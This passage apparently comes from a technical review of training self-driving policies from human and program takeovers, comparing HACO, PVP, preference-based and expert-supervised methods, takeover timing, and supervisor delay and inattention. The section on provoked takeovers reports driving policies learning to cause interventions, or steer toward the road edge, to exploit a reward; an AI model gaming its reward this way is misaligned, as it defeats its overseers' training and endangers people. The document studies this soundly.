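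The last part, Q_int, estimates the total discounted cost of future takeovers. HACO charges a cost only at the first step of each takeover:

*C* = 1 − (*a*ₙ · *a*ₕ) / (|*a*ₙ| |*a*ₕ|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two actions, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Each action is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration, where positive values mean steering left and pressing the throttle. In the parked-car example, the policy's action might be (−0.1, 0.4) and the person's (0.6, −0.2). Their cosine similarity is −0.54, so the cost is 1 − (−0.54) = 1.54, out of a maximum of 2.

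The penalty uses the cosine because people react late. By the time the person turns the wheel, the policy may already be correcting itself and proposing (0.3, −0.1). This points in the same direction as the person's action, so the penalty is zero. A fixed penalty of 1 per takeover would punish the policy for correcting itself. When Li and colleagues tried a fixed penalty, the policy learned to stay where it started and completed no test drives.

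The cosine ignores how strong an action is. If the policy brakes at 5 percent and the person at 100 percent, with no steering in either case, the takeover cost is zero, although the difference might decide whether the car hits a pedestrian. The proxy value can still differ between the two actions.

The style of supervision also mattered. When the person took over less often and drove for longer each time, the success rate was 0.40 instead of 0.83. Li and colleagues ran each of these variants only once.

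### PVP

PVP gives the two actions fixed target values, +1 for the person's and −1 for the policy's:

*L*_PV = [Q(*s*, *a*ₕ) − 1]² + [Q(*s*, *a*ₙ) + 1]²

Multiplied out, this is

2[Q(*s*, *a*ₙ) − Q(*s*, *a*ₕ)] + Q(*s*, *a*ₕ)² + Q(*s*, *a*ₙ)² + 2

The first part is HACO's difference, doubled. The squares are new, and they stop the values from growing without limit.

Suppose that before one update on the parked-car takeover, the value network gives 0.1 to the person's action and 0.2 to the policy's, so the mistake has the higher value. This example treats the values as two separate numbers for simplicity, although an update to a real network changes many values at once. The loss is 0.9² + 1.2² = 2.25. Its slope is 2 × (0.1 − 1) = −1.8 for the person's action and 2 × (0.2 + 1) = 2.4 for the policy's. With a step size of 0.1, the first value rises by 0.18 to 0.28 and the second falls by 0.24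 to −0.04.

The TD loss also applies to the person's action, because the car carried it out:

*L*_TD = [Q(*s*, *a*) − γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′)]²

The maximum is over the actions available in the next state. If that maximum is 0.3 and γ is 0.99, the target is 0.297, and this loss raises the value of the person's action by another 0.04, to 0.32. After one update, the order of preference has reversed, and the policy network shifts toward braking and steering left.

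HACO's difference term would move each value by 0.1 at every update. After a hundred updates the values would be 10.1 and −9.8 if nothing else limited them, while PVP's labels would have brought them close to 1 and −1. Peng and colleagues found that proxy values trained with the CQL term grew much larger in practice, and that the person's actions became harder to distinguish from the policy's.

TD learning then spreads the labels to steps that have none. If the best action at some step has a value of 1, the action that led there moves toward 0.99, and one taken ten steps earlier moves toward 0.90. The policy can therefore learn from stretches where the person never touched the controls. When Peng and colleagues switched TD learning off, the success rate in MetaDrive fell from 0.86 to 0.22.

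PVP stores takeover steps and other steps in separate buffers and draws half of each training batch from each buffer, as IWR does. Before this change, the policy sometimes failed to pull away at the start of a drive, even though the supervisor had shown it how several times. Pulling away takes only a moment, so few examples of it reached the training batches. If takeover steps make up 5 percent of the data, a random batch of 100 steps contains about five of them, while a balanced batch contains 50.

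In CARLA, removing the balance and discarding the steps without takeovers each reduced PVP's success rate from 0.73 to 0.33. A version with random variation in its actions reached 0.20. Its supervisors complained that the car kept oscillating, which made it hard for them to respond when the car suddenly headed for the roadside. Each of these lower figures comes from a single run, so the order is more reliable than the exact numbers.

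### Provoked takeovers

A policy can learn to cause takeovers if the learning rule rewards them. Peng and colleagues saw this while developing PVP, when they tried the natural reward of +1 for the person's actions and −1 for those the person rejects. The car never carries out a rejected action, so there is no next state from which to calculate that action's TD target, and only the +1 remains. With γ = 0.99, a drive in which the person stays at the wheel forever is then worth 100, and one in which the policy drives perfectly is worth 0. The policy learned to misbehave constantly so that the person would keep driving, and it learned nothing else however much the person intervened.

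When HACO was trained without its takeover cost, the car headed for the edge of the road and completed no test drives. The learning rule lowers the value of the action the person rejects, but it doesn't directly lower the values of the actions that led up to it. Temporal-difference learning passes the high value of the person's correction back to those earlier actions, so the policy learns to steer toward the edge of the road. The full method also passes the takeover cost back to them, which cancels this effect.

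PVP has no separate takeover cost, and its formula could also let a policy learn to provoke takeovers. The −1 applies only to the rejected action, while the action just before it can inherit a value close to 1 because a good escape was still available. The published results show no such collapse. One possible reason is that no label exceeds 1, which limits how attractive a rescue can become. When Peng and colleagues replaced PVP's labels with the CQL term, success in CARLA fell to 0.27, but that score does not show whether the policy was provoking takeovers.

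### Unaided tests in MetaDrive

Policies trained with HACO for 30,000 steps reached their destination in 83 percent of unaided drives through unfamiliar scenes, averaged over three training runs. SAC, the best reinforcement learning method in the comparison, reached 82 percent after a million steps. PVP later reached 86 percent after 40,000 steps. The HACO and PVP results are good for about an hour of supervision, although roughly one drive in six or seven still failed.

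When Peng and colleagues ran HACO for comparison, it succeeded in only 14 percent of drives. They used a keyboard for their main comparison and repeated the experiment with other controls.

| Method | Experiment | Control device | Training steps | Steps driven by the person | Unaided success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | Li and colleagues | Steering wheel | 30,000 | 28% | 0.83 |
| HACO | Peng and colleagues | Steering wheel | 40,000 | 53% | 0.36 |
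| | | Keyboard | 40,000 | 48% | 0.14 |
| | | Gamepad | 40,000 | 71% | 0.00 |
| PVP | Peng and colleagues | Steering wheel | 40,000 | 26% | 0.81 |
| | | Keyboard | 40,000 | 37% | 0.86 |
| | | Gamepad | 40,000 | 19% | 0.92 |

The control device explains part of the gap. People tend to push a gamepad's stick all the way, and HACO's unlimited values reinforce these extreme actions. But HACO still reached only 0.36 with a steering wheel, the device used in the original experiment. A shortage of data cannot explain this, because the later runs were longer and the person drove for a larger share of them.

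The supervisors also differed. One person supervised each run, and Li and colleagues' own test with less frequent takeovers shows how much supervision style can matter. Chance may have contributed too, since the later figures for HACO come from single runs. But the three original runs varied by only about 0.04, so variation between runs probably doesn't explain a drop of nearly half.

The settings are another possible cause. The rerun used batches of 128 steps instead of 1,024, learning rates three times as high, and a value of 1 instead of 10 for a setting that controls the CQL term. No experiment changed these one at a time. All three HACO researchers also worked on PVP, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation, and the rerun is not an independent replication. The rerun's 0.14 is a poor estimate of what HACO can do, though another team can't count on reaching the original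 0.83. The steering-wheel runs give the fairest comparison between the methods, with PVP scoring 0.81 and HACO 0.36 in one run each.

PVP's figures are probably somewhat too high as well. Peng and colleagues tested the policy at many points during training and reported the best result, as they did for the other methods they trained with human supervisors. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 80 percent and the researchers tested ten saved versions on 50 drives each, the best of the ten would score about 89 percent on average by luck alone. Testing the chosen version again on new drives would remove this bias.

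Success rates also don't measure how the car drives. People usually rescue a car by slowing it down, so HACO's corrections were mostly braking, and the policy learned to drive slowly and yield too often at intersections. MetaDrive's reward, which HACO was not trained on, increases with progress and speed. HACO scored 349 points per test drive, compared with SAC's 387, though it reached the destination about as often.

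### Unaided tests in CARLA

Li and colleagues also trained HACO in one CARLA town and tested it in another, using a simplified overhead view instead of a camera image. HACO succeeded in only 35 percent of test drives after 8,000 training steps, or about ten minutes of supervision. The reinforcement learning algorithm PPO needed 500,000 steps to reach the same success rate. HACO averaged 12 safety violations per test drive, compared with 81 for PPO.

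PVP reached 73 percent in CARLA after 24,000 steps, of which the person drove about 6,600. In the same experiment, IWR reached 60 percent, HG-DAgger 47 percent and HACO 40 percent. Peng and colleagues trained and tested all of them in the same town, so these results are for driving on familiar streets.

PVP's 73 percent and HACO's original 35 percent are therefore not comparable, and PPO's results confirm this. PPO reached 35 percent in an unfamiliar town in Li and colleagues' experiments, but completed no drives in a familiar town in Peng and colleagues' experiments, even after twice as many steps. The tasks or training settings must have differed in ways that affected the results more than the change of town did.

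All these results are early. At OpenGigaflow's reported speed, the million steps that SAC needed would take about a tenth of a second to simulate, not counting learning time. Saving steps matters less in such a simulator, if someone can write a suitable reward, but it still matters in a real car, where every step takes real time.

Newer methods often combine takeovers with other kinds of training. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* keeps training the policy with reinforcement learning after the human guidance ends, so the policy isn't necessarily limited by the person's skill. H-DSAC, which builds on PVP, estimates the whole range of possible outcomes instead of only their average, but it had nearly as many training crashes as PVP.

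## Learning from the seconds before a takeover

A takeover shows a policy how to recover from a dangerous situation, but the mistake that caused it came earlier. If the policy drifts toward a parked car for a second and a half before the person reacts, the recorded correction begins when the car is already badly placed. A policy that copies this correction learns to swerve late and hard, not to stay in its lane.

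The earlier steps are hard to use because nobody has shown what the policy should have done in them. IWR treats them as correct driving, which teaches the policy to drift again. Rewarding the whole drive has the same problem. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) explains that when a robot succeeds at a task because a person intervened, crediting every step also reinforces the mistakes that made the intervention necessary. Its method credits only the steps the policy takes after the person hands back control. The bad steps then get no credit, but the policy still doesn't learn what it should have done in them.

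### Preference optimisation

HACO and PVP train a value network on pairs of actions, the person's *a*⁺ and the policy's rejected *a*⁻. Preference optimisation does without the value network and changes the policy's own probabilities, so that *a*⁺ becomes more likely relative to *a*⁻. The technique is best known from language models, where people pick the better of two answers. A basic version of the loss is

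*L*_pref = −log σ(β log π(*a*⁺ | *s*) − β log π(*a*⁻ | *s*))

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference.

Suppose that near the parked car the policy brakes with probability 0.2 and drives straight on with probability 0.6, and the person prefers braking. With β = 1, the σ term is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, and the loss is 1.39. If training swaps the two probabilities, the σ term rises to 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.29. The loss then pushes the policy to change only a third as strongly, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly have less influence on training. For continuous steering, π is a probability density, and the formula works the same way.

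The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so training can reduce it by making both actions less likely, as long as the rejected action's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to other actions that nobody recommended. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known version, limits this drift by comparing each probability with the one a fixed reference policy gives the same action. Other versions add an ordinary imitation loss.

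### Corrections for states the car never reached

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, apply each correction to the states that the policy was about to reach. Their method, PPL, works as follows in MetaDrive:

1. Once a second, the program calculates where the car will go over the next ten steps if it holds its current action, and draws this path on the screen.
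2. If the path leads to a crash or off the road, the person takes over for those ten steps.
3. At each step of the takeover, the program calculates where the policy's rejected action would have taken the car over the next four steps.
4. It stores the current state and the four predicted states, each with the same pair of actions, the person's as preferred and the policy's as rejected.

The policy then trains on the preference loss for these states, plus an imitation loss for the states in which the person really drove.

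A person who can see the forecast takes over before the self-driving car gets close to the parked car, so the recording contains no view of its bumper from up close. The predicted states include these close approaches, but their labels are guesses because the person chose the action for the current state and might choose a different one 0.4 seconds later. A longer forecast covers more dangerous states, but their labels are less reliable. In MetaDrive, success was highest with four predicted steps and fell with much longer forecasts.

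Cai and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound on how far the policy's expected total reward *J*(π_n) can fall below the person's:

*J*(π_h) − *J*(π_n) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

ε measures how far training is from matching the person's own preference loss, δ_pref measures how wrong the borrowed labels are, and δ_dist measures how much the stored states differ from those the policy visits. A longer forecast reduces δ_dist and increases δ_pref. The bound describes this trade-off well but guarantees nothing in MetaDrive, because both δ terms measure the distance between a finite list of recorded examples and a continuous distribution. With the measure Cai and colleagues use, that distance is always 1, its maximum, so the full formula allows a gap at least twice as large as any that could occur.

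Five university students with driving licences and video game experience supervised training in the main driving comparison. After 10,000 training steps, PPL's policy succeeded in 76 percent of unaided drives, compared with 46 percent for PVP and 11 percent for HACO. The students drove for 29 percent of the steps with PPL and 49 percent with PVP. The PPL session took 12 minutes. PPL learned faster than PVP in this comparison, but PVP reached 86 percent in its original experiment after four times as many steps, so it is unclear whether PPL would still perform better after longer training.

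The on-screen forecast may have helped the students time their takeovers, regardless of the learning rule. In a second comparison, Cai and colleagues replaced the students with a trained driving program that used the same forecast to decide when to take over under every method. PPL reached 80 percent after 6,000 steps, while PVP reached 56 percent after 10,000, so better-timed takeovers cannot fully explain PPL's advantage.

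The program also supervised the ablations, in which the researchers removed or changed one part of the method at a time. The full method scored 81 percent. It scored 42 percent without the preference loss and 4 percent without the imitation loss, as one might expect, since the preference loss constrains only a ratio. When the policy imitated the person's action in the predicted states, it scored 36 percent, lower than with no predicted states at all. Apparently, the person's action is better than the rejected one in those states but still not the right action.

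### Alternating imitation and preference

PPL learned from compact lists of numbers in a light simulator. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied preference optimisation to a policy that drives in CARLA from six cameras. The policy first learned from recorded driving and was then corrected using takeovers.

The supervisor was PDM-Lite, a hand-written driving program that reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator. Researchers call such a program a privileged expert. It ran alongside the policy and took over for two seconds when it predicted a collision or when its steering differed from the policy's by more than 0.2. Each round of training then had three steps:

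1. The current policy drives routes of the kinds it handles badly, and the expert's takeovers supply roughly 6,000 to 8,600 new examples.
2. In a DAgger step, the policy imitates the expert on all the data so far, old and new.
3. In a preference step, the policy trains on the new takeovers, with the expert's action as preferred and the policy's own most probable action as rejected.

The policy chooses from fixed menus, with 4,096 possible paths and a few settings each for steering, throttle and brake, so it assigns every option an explicit probability. The preference loss is

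*L* = −log σ(β log π(*a*⁺ | *s*) − β log π(*a*⁻ | *s*) − *m*) + log σ(−*m*)

where the margin *m* is 0.1. Once the expert's action is the policy's first choice, *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are the same action and the loss is exactly zero. Training therefore stops pushing on examples that the policy already gets right.

Imitation comes first because preference optimisation can do little for a policy that gives the expert's action almost no probability. In ablation runs, the original policy completed 25.4 percent of test routes successfully. Imitation alone raised this to 29.8 percent, preference optimisation alone to 33.2 percent, and the two together to 34.9 percent. Further rounds raised it to 40.8 percent, but the gains stopped after the fourth round. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the underlying network, which detects traffic lights as objects but does not recognise their colour.

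TakeAD still learns only from the two seconds after the expert takes control. The rejected actions are those the policy would choose while the expert is already rescuing the car, so training doesn't correct the driving that led to the danger.

### Warnings in words

Largely the same researchers addressed that gap in March 2026 with *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents TakeVLA, which builds on SimLingo, a vision-language-action driving model. SimLingo takes a front-camera image and a text prompt, writes a short sentence about what to do and why, and then plans a path and speed with that sentence as part of its input.

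This makes it possible to correct the driving by correcting the sentence. PDM-Lite again supervises, and takes over for 2.5 seconds when a collision is less than a second away at constant speed and heading, when the policy fails to slow down behind another vehicle, or when the car gets stuck. The training data contain no expert driving for the second before each takeover, but the program can label those frames with a warning that matches the reason for the takeover, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. On these frames, training adjusts only the model's text and sets no target for the path or speed. The method relies on the link between language and action that SimLingo learned earlier to turn a more urgent sentence into earlier braking.

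One warning covers a whole second, although the right speed and position change during that second. In a second stage, which Gao and colleagues call Scenario Dreaming, the model learns better responses by trial and error. The program rebuilds the scene around a takeover as a simple map of moving boxes and simulates two seconds of it. The model produces eight candidate responses for each scene. A response's reward falls as its path gets farther from the expert's, and each time step with a collision subtracts another 30 points before discounting.

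The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each candidate's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If seven candidates score −5 and an eighth crashes and scores −40, the seven get +0.38 each and the crash gets −2.65. Training then makes the seven slightly more likely and the crash much less likely. The other vehicles in the reconstruction repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy does, so the policy cannot learn from it how a driver would respond to being cut off.

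### Testing whether an escape remains

Another possibility is to work out what the expert would have done at every moment before a crash and train the policy on those actions. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this expert, PDM-Lite, would have avoided the crash, by simulating its plans from thousands of states in the last seconds before collisions in CARLA. Only 55 percent of its plans from the final second avoided the crash, compared with 72 percent over the final two seconds.

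PDM-Lite does poorly here because it reacts to a predicted collision mainly by braking along its planned path, which is sometimes not enough. Zhong and colleagues' version can also shift the path sideways in steps of 20 centimetres, up to three metres, and in junctions it can slow to half or a quarter of its speed instead of stopping in the way. These changes raised the two figures to 69 and 81 percent. Time still limited the improved expert, which avoided the collision from 95 percent of the states between 1.6 and 2 seconds beforehand, but from only 58 percent of those in the last 0.4 seconds.

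The same short simulations, called rollouts, decide when to take over. Each looks up to two seconds ahead, using the car's real control rules and a simple model of its motion, and assumes that other road users hold their current controls. When the expert predicts a collision and calls for emergency braking, the program goes through these steps:

1. It simulates full braking on the current path. If that avoids the collision, the policy keeps control.
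2. If braking fails, it searches the sideways shifts and reduced speeds for a plan that hits nothing and stays within the permitted lanes.
3. If it finds one and the collision is less than a second away, the expert takes over. Between 1 and 1.5 seconds, the search has to succeed in two of four consecutive frames first.
4. If it finds none and the collision is less than a second away, it brakes as hard as possible.

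The researchers collected data in two separate runs. In the first, the policy drove until it crashed or broke a traffic rule. The expert then showed how to recover, and the program labelled each state from the two seconds before the failure with a path and speed from the expert. In the second, the expert took over before the crash, following the steps above. The runs had to be separate because a timely takeover prevents the failures that the first run is meant to record.

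They also restricted the expert to road users that the policy's camera could see, and discarded the frames before a collision if the other vehicle was out of view. Otherwise the policy would have had to learn to brake for something it couldn't see. The restricted expert drives worse by itself than PDM-Lite, but it gives the policy examples it can follow. The policy then learned from these examples by plain imitation, without a preference loss.

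### Results on Bench2Drive

All three CARLA methods were tested on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes. Its driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. Its success rate is the share of routes completed in time without an infraction. No supervisor intervenes in these tests. The table compares each policy with its own starting point.

| Method | Driving score before | Driving score after | Success before | Success after |
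|---|---|---|---|---|
| TakeAD | 61.82 | 71.39 | 25.4% | 40.8% |
| TakeVLA | 84.79 | 89.72 | 64.8% | 73.7% |
| RoG-DAgger | 85.98 | 90.11 | 65.2% | 73.3% |

RoG-DAgger started from a version of SimLingo with a newer language model. It scored 5.0 points higher than the published SimLingo's 85.07, and its success rate was 6.0 percentage points higher than SimLingo's 67.3 percent. With SimLingo's original language model, RoG-DAgger still scored 89.21 with a success rate of 73.8 percent, so the newer language model does not explain the improvement.

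TakeVLA and RoG-DAgger perform about equally well. Their success rates differ by 0.4 points, less than the roughly 1.4 points by which RoG-DAgger's own rate varied across three training runs. Results can differ much more between laboratories. PDM-Lite, which does not learn, succeeded on 83.5 percent of routes in the tables of Liu and Gao's team and on 92.3 percent in that of Zhong and colleagues. That gap is as large as the improvement from either TakeVLA or RoG-DAgger, so before-and-after figures from one team are more informative than a ranking across teams.

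The ablations test more directly whether the seconds before a takeover matter. In TakeVLA's first round, ordinary takeover data raised the success rate from 64.8 to 68.5 percent. The rate was 68.0 percent when the labels were reworded to sound more urgent. Adding warnings for the second before takeover brought it to 68.4 percent, a gain of less than one route out of 220. The warnings had a clearer effect on the average time to collision with road users ahead, which grew from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds as the policy kept more distance.

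In RoG-DAgger, removing the examples from before the takeover cut the success rate by 5.6 points. Removing examples also reduces the number of training steps, so Zhong and colleagues repeated the test with roughly equal numbers of steps, and the success rate still fell by 5.1 points. A likely reason this result differs from TakeVLA's is that RoG-DAgger supplies a specific path and speed for each earlier state, while TakeVLA supplies a general warning. But the two methods differ in many other ways, and each ablation of RoG-DAgger used only one trained policy.

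Removing the expert's sideways shifts and extra speeds lowered the score by 5.6 points, and letting the expert see everything again lowered it by 2.9. Dropping the run with preventive takeovers lowered it the most, by 7.7 points. Cutting the full mixture down to the same number of examples lowered it by only 1.5, so the kind of data mattered more than the amount.

Even the best of these policies fails on about 58 of the 220 routes. Zhong and colleagues also report improvements on the Longest6 v2 and Fail2Drive benchmarks.

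### When to take over

A supervisor who takes over early can prevent a crash, but the policy then never enters the situation it might have mishandled. The data contain no example of that situation, and nobody finds out whether the policy would have recovered. Waiting longer produces more informative data, but if the supervisor waits too long, no manoeuvre can prevent the collision.

A fixed warning time cannot strike this balance at all speeds. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. A rule that assumes constant speed and acts one second before impact, like TakeVLA's, acts 10 metres away when the car is travelling at 36 kilometres an hour. The car needs only 6.25 metres to stop, so the policy still had almost 0.4 seconds to start braking on its own. At 72 kilometres an hour the rule acts 20 metres away, but the car needs 25 metres to stop,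 so only steering can still avoid the obstacle.

Zhong and colleagues compared four takeover rules on the same recordings of a policy driving in CARLA. The rules ran in the background without taking control, so the researchers could see what happened when nobody intervened. They analysed 276 driving episodes that ended in a collision and 699 that did not. They counted a rule as correct if its first takeover signal came in the last two seconds before the collision. Precision is the share of a rule's first signals in collision episodes that fell in this window, and recall is the share of all collisions that had such a signal.

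| Takeover rule | Called in last 2 s | Called earlier | Never called | Precision | Recall | Calls in episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG-DAgger's rollouts | 180 | 40 | 56 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 204 |
| Collision within 1 s at constant velocity | 138 | 133 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 416 |
| Steering differs from expert's | 39 | 235 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 618 |
| Policy fails to slow down | 14 | 259 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 660 |

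The rules based on disagreement with the expert did worst. Two good drivers may steer differently around the same obstacle, so disagreement often occurs when nothing is wrong.

The precision of 0.82 excludes episodes without a collision. If the 204 calls in those episodes count as false alarms, precision falls to 0.42 for the rollouts and 0.20 for constant velocity. Near misses may have justified some of those calls, but the policy avoided a collision without help every time. The analysis also excludes 58 episodes in which the expert could not represent the obstacle or the other road user was out of view. Counting all 58 as misses would lower the rollouts' recall to 0.54.

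The rollouts are better than the constant-velocity rule for collecting data but worse for protecting the car. They never called for a takeover in 56 of the 276 collisions, or 20 percent, while the constant-velocity rule missed five. An early takeover counts as an error in this analysis but would usually still have prevented the crash. Anyone supervising a real vehicle would therefore have reason to prefer the cruder constant-velocity rule, or to use it as a backup.

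Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of timing by making takeovers earlier or later in cases where the rollouts had found an escape. With the normal timing, 11.1 percent still ended in a collision with the road user that had prompted the takeover. Delaying the takeover by 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about four metres, raised this to 28.0 percent. Taking over up to 0.3 seconds earlier brought no clear benefit. When the rollouts found no escape, only 17.1 percent of cases ended in such a collision, so the search was often just too cautious or too narrow to find one.

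The evidence that early takeover harms learning is less direct. Zhong and colleagues built a version of TakeVLA without its reinforcement learning stage and trained it on the same routes. Its earlier and more frequent takeovers produced about three times as many examples as RoG-DAgger's, yet it reached a success rate of only 67.4 percent. Giving it the improved expert did not help. However, the two data collections differed in more than timing, and the ablation removed preventive takeovers instead of moving them earlier. Changing only the moment of takeover and retraining the policy would test the claim directly.

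### Programs in place of people

TakeAD, TakeVLA and RoG-DAgger all use a privileged expert instead of a human supervisor. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that takeovers normally come from people and say they chose PDM-Lite for consistency, quality and scale. Zhong and colleagues collected their data in about 15 hours by running 24 copies of CARLA at once, while a person can watch only one. A program also applies the same rule every time, so they could delay its takeovers by exactly 0.3 seconds and attribute the extra collisions to the delay.

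These experiments cannot show how well a person would do the job. The expert knows every position exactly, never looks away and needs no time to reach for a wheel. A person also cannot simulate dozens of sideways shifts before deciding to intervene. People may also time their takeovers differently on purpose. *MILE* (2025), which models when people intervene with robots, notes that a person may wait for a recoverable failure before taking control, and that its own model does not capture this. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used takeovers recorded on real roads. In simulated tests, a method that allows for late and needless takeovers worked better than preference pairs that treat every takeover as correct.

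High test scores also do not mean that training was safe. RoG-DAgger deliberately lets the policy crash in one of its two runs, and 44 percent of its new training examples come from episodes with collisions.

Human takeovers can provide data for the same kind of learning. In *CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a driver wearing a virtual-reality headset supervised a vision-language-action model and took over when a hazard developed. *CoReVLA* then used DPO to train the model to prefer the driver's actions to its own. On Dev10, a subset of Bench2Drive, the model's driving score rose from 53.26 to 72.18 and its success rate from 20 to 50 percent. Neither figure is comparable with the results for 220 routes. The driver supervised replays of scenes in which the model had already crashed or got stuck, which is much easier than noticing the one dangerous moment in an hour of uneventful driving.

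## Delay, error and fatigue in the human supervisor

Every method that learns from human takeover assumes an attentive and competent supervisor. A late or missed takeover leaves the car unprotected and makes bad driving look acceptable in the data. Training studies rarely measure how often this happens, so most of the evidence comes from research on drivers of partly automated cars.

### From noticing to regaining control

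A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, decide to intervene, move a hand or foot, and then steady the car. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 14 metres every second. If the supervisor takes a second to notice a drift, half a second to decide and half a second to turn the wheel, the car travels about 28 metres before it starts to respond.

Recordings of real driving show the later stages best, because they time the driver's action precisely but can't show when the driver first saw the problem. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. The cars had Level 2 assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. The main analysis covers 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another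 vehicle, not turning off or stopping at a light. In takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver began before the system switched off 65.6 percent of the time. The median lead across all these takeovers was 0.08 seconds.

Wang and Zhou fitted a formula for human braking to 822 takeovers and compared it with how the assisted car had approached the vehicle ahead. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing the gap faster than the formula predicted, but adding this measure barely improved predictions of when a takeover would happen. If supervisors also compare a policy with their own driving, they may interrupt one that drives safely but in an unfamiliar way.

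The danger often grows after the driver has taken over. In 2,031 cases, the gap to the vehicle ahead was still closing when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of them, the time to collision (the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing) fell lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the conflicts in which the gap was closing were still unresolved after five seconds.

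Some of this is due to physics, not poor driving. If *s* is the gap and *c* the closing speed, the time to collision starts to rise only when braking reduces *c* at a rate above *c*²/*s*. Suppose a car is closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 30 metres ahead, and braking reduces the closing speed by 2 metres per second every second. The time to collision falls from 3 seconds to about 2.2 before it recovers, yet the car stops closing with five metres to spare. The recordings also can't show what would have happened if the driver had left the system on.

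Delay affects the training data as well as the car. The fitted formula includes a delay of 0.34 seconds, which covers the driver, the vehicle and the signal processing. At ten steps a second, this delay lasts three or four steps. A program that stores the person's action with the current state therefore pairs the action with a situation the person has not yet responded to.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this delay into a model of the first seconds after a handover. The action that reaches the car at step *t* is the one the driver chose *d* steps earlier. The model also makes the driver's distance estimates less precise and gives extra weight to objects that approach quickly. In an experiment with 41 people, a version that kept re-estimating these limits from the driver's actions predicted hazardous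 takeovers earlier than one with fixed values. A learning algorithm could use such a model to match each correction with the state that prompted it, but HACO and PVP don't do this.

### Takeovers with and without a request

In most laboratory studies of takeover, the car asks the driver to take control, so researchers can measure the response time from that request. Wang and Zhou cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues, which estimated how takeover time varies with the time available, the urgency, the kind of alert and whatever else the driver is doing. They also cite Eriksson and Stanton, who in 2017 reported takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in situations that were not urgent. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 26 metres in the shortest of those times and 357 metres in the longest. Drivers under no pressure have little reason to hurry, so the longest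 times are a poor guide to emergencies. But slow responses matter most for safety, and an average takeover time does not show them.

A training supervisor gets no request to take over, because the policy usually cannot detect that it is about to fail. The supervisor has to notice the problem unprompted. A driving simulator experiment led by Camila Correa-Jullian at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared takeovers with and without a request.

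In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026), participants used a simulated car with Level 3 automation, which drives by itself but may need the driver to take over. The car followed another vehicle at 56 to 61 kilometres an hour and kept a safe distance until a random moment between two and four minutes into the drive, when it began to follow too closely. In half of the drives, once the time to collision fell below five seconds, a message on the screen told the driver to brake. Each person drove with and without the warning, in light and in heavy traffic.

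*Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, from UC Davis, reports a collision probability of 6 percent with a timely warning and up to 52 percent without one. The 52 percent probably comes from the worst condition, so the average effect of the warning may be smaller. The summary lists 72 participants, but Correa-Jullian and colleagues kept only 50 after removing invalid runs. Drivers could also crash after regaining control, so the collision figures don't separate those who noticed too late from those who noticed in time and then drove badly.

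The 52 percent figure is probably too pessimistic for the start of a training session. The participants had practised responding to a warning, so they might have assumed that all was well when none came. A training supervisor knows that no warning will come, and an untrained policy makes mistakes often enough to keep the supervisor alert. Late in training, the policy may drive well for minutes at a time, which makes the supervisor's task more like the one in the experiment.

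Adding a warning to the policy would help only with failures the policy can detect, because a system cannot warn about a vehicle it has not registered. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, the vehicle was visible on video but was missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals.

### When nobody takes over

A dataset of takeovers leaves out cases where the driver should have taken over but didn't. The best-known example happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the automated system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over, had been looking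 down at a phone streaming a television show. She took the wheel less than a second before impact and braked only afterward.

The car was travelling at roughly 70 kilometres an hour, so it was more than 100 metres away when the system detected her. A driver who noticed her at half that distance, reacted within a second and braked hard could have stopped in time. The takeover failed because the operator did not notice her early enough, a problem that driving skill and quick reflexes do not solve. The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less carefully as it proves reliable.

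People struggle to sustain attention even without distractions. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like hand for occasional double jumps, and found that they missed more of them after the first half hour. Takeover training can create similar conditions as the policy improves and the supervisor has less to do. If the policy's dangerous proposals fall from 10 percent of steps to 1 percent while the supervisor's miss rate rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, the same number of dangerous actions gets through.

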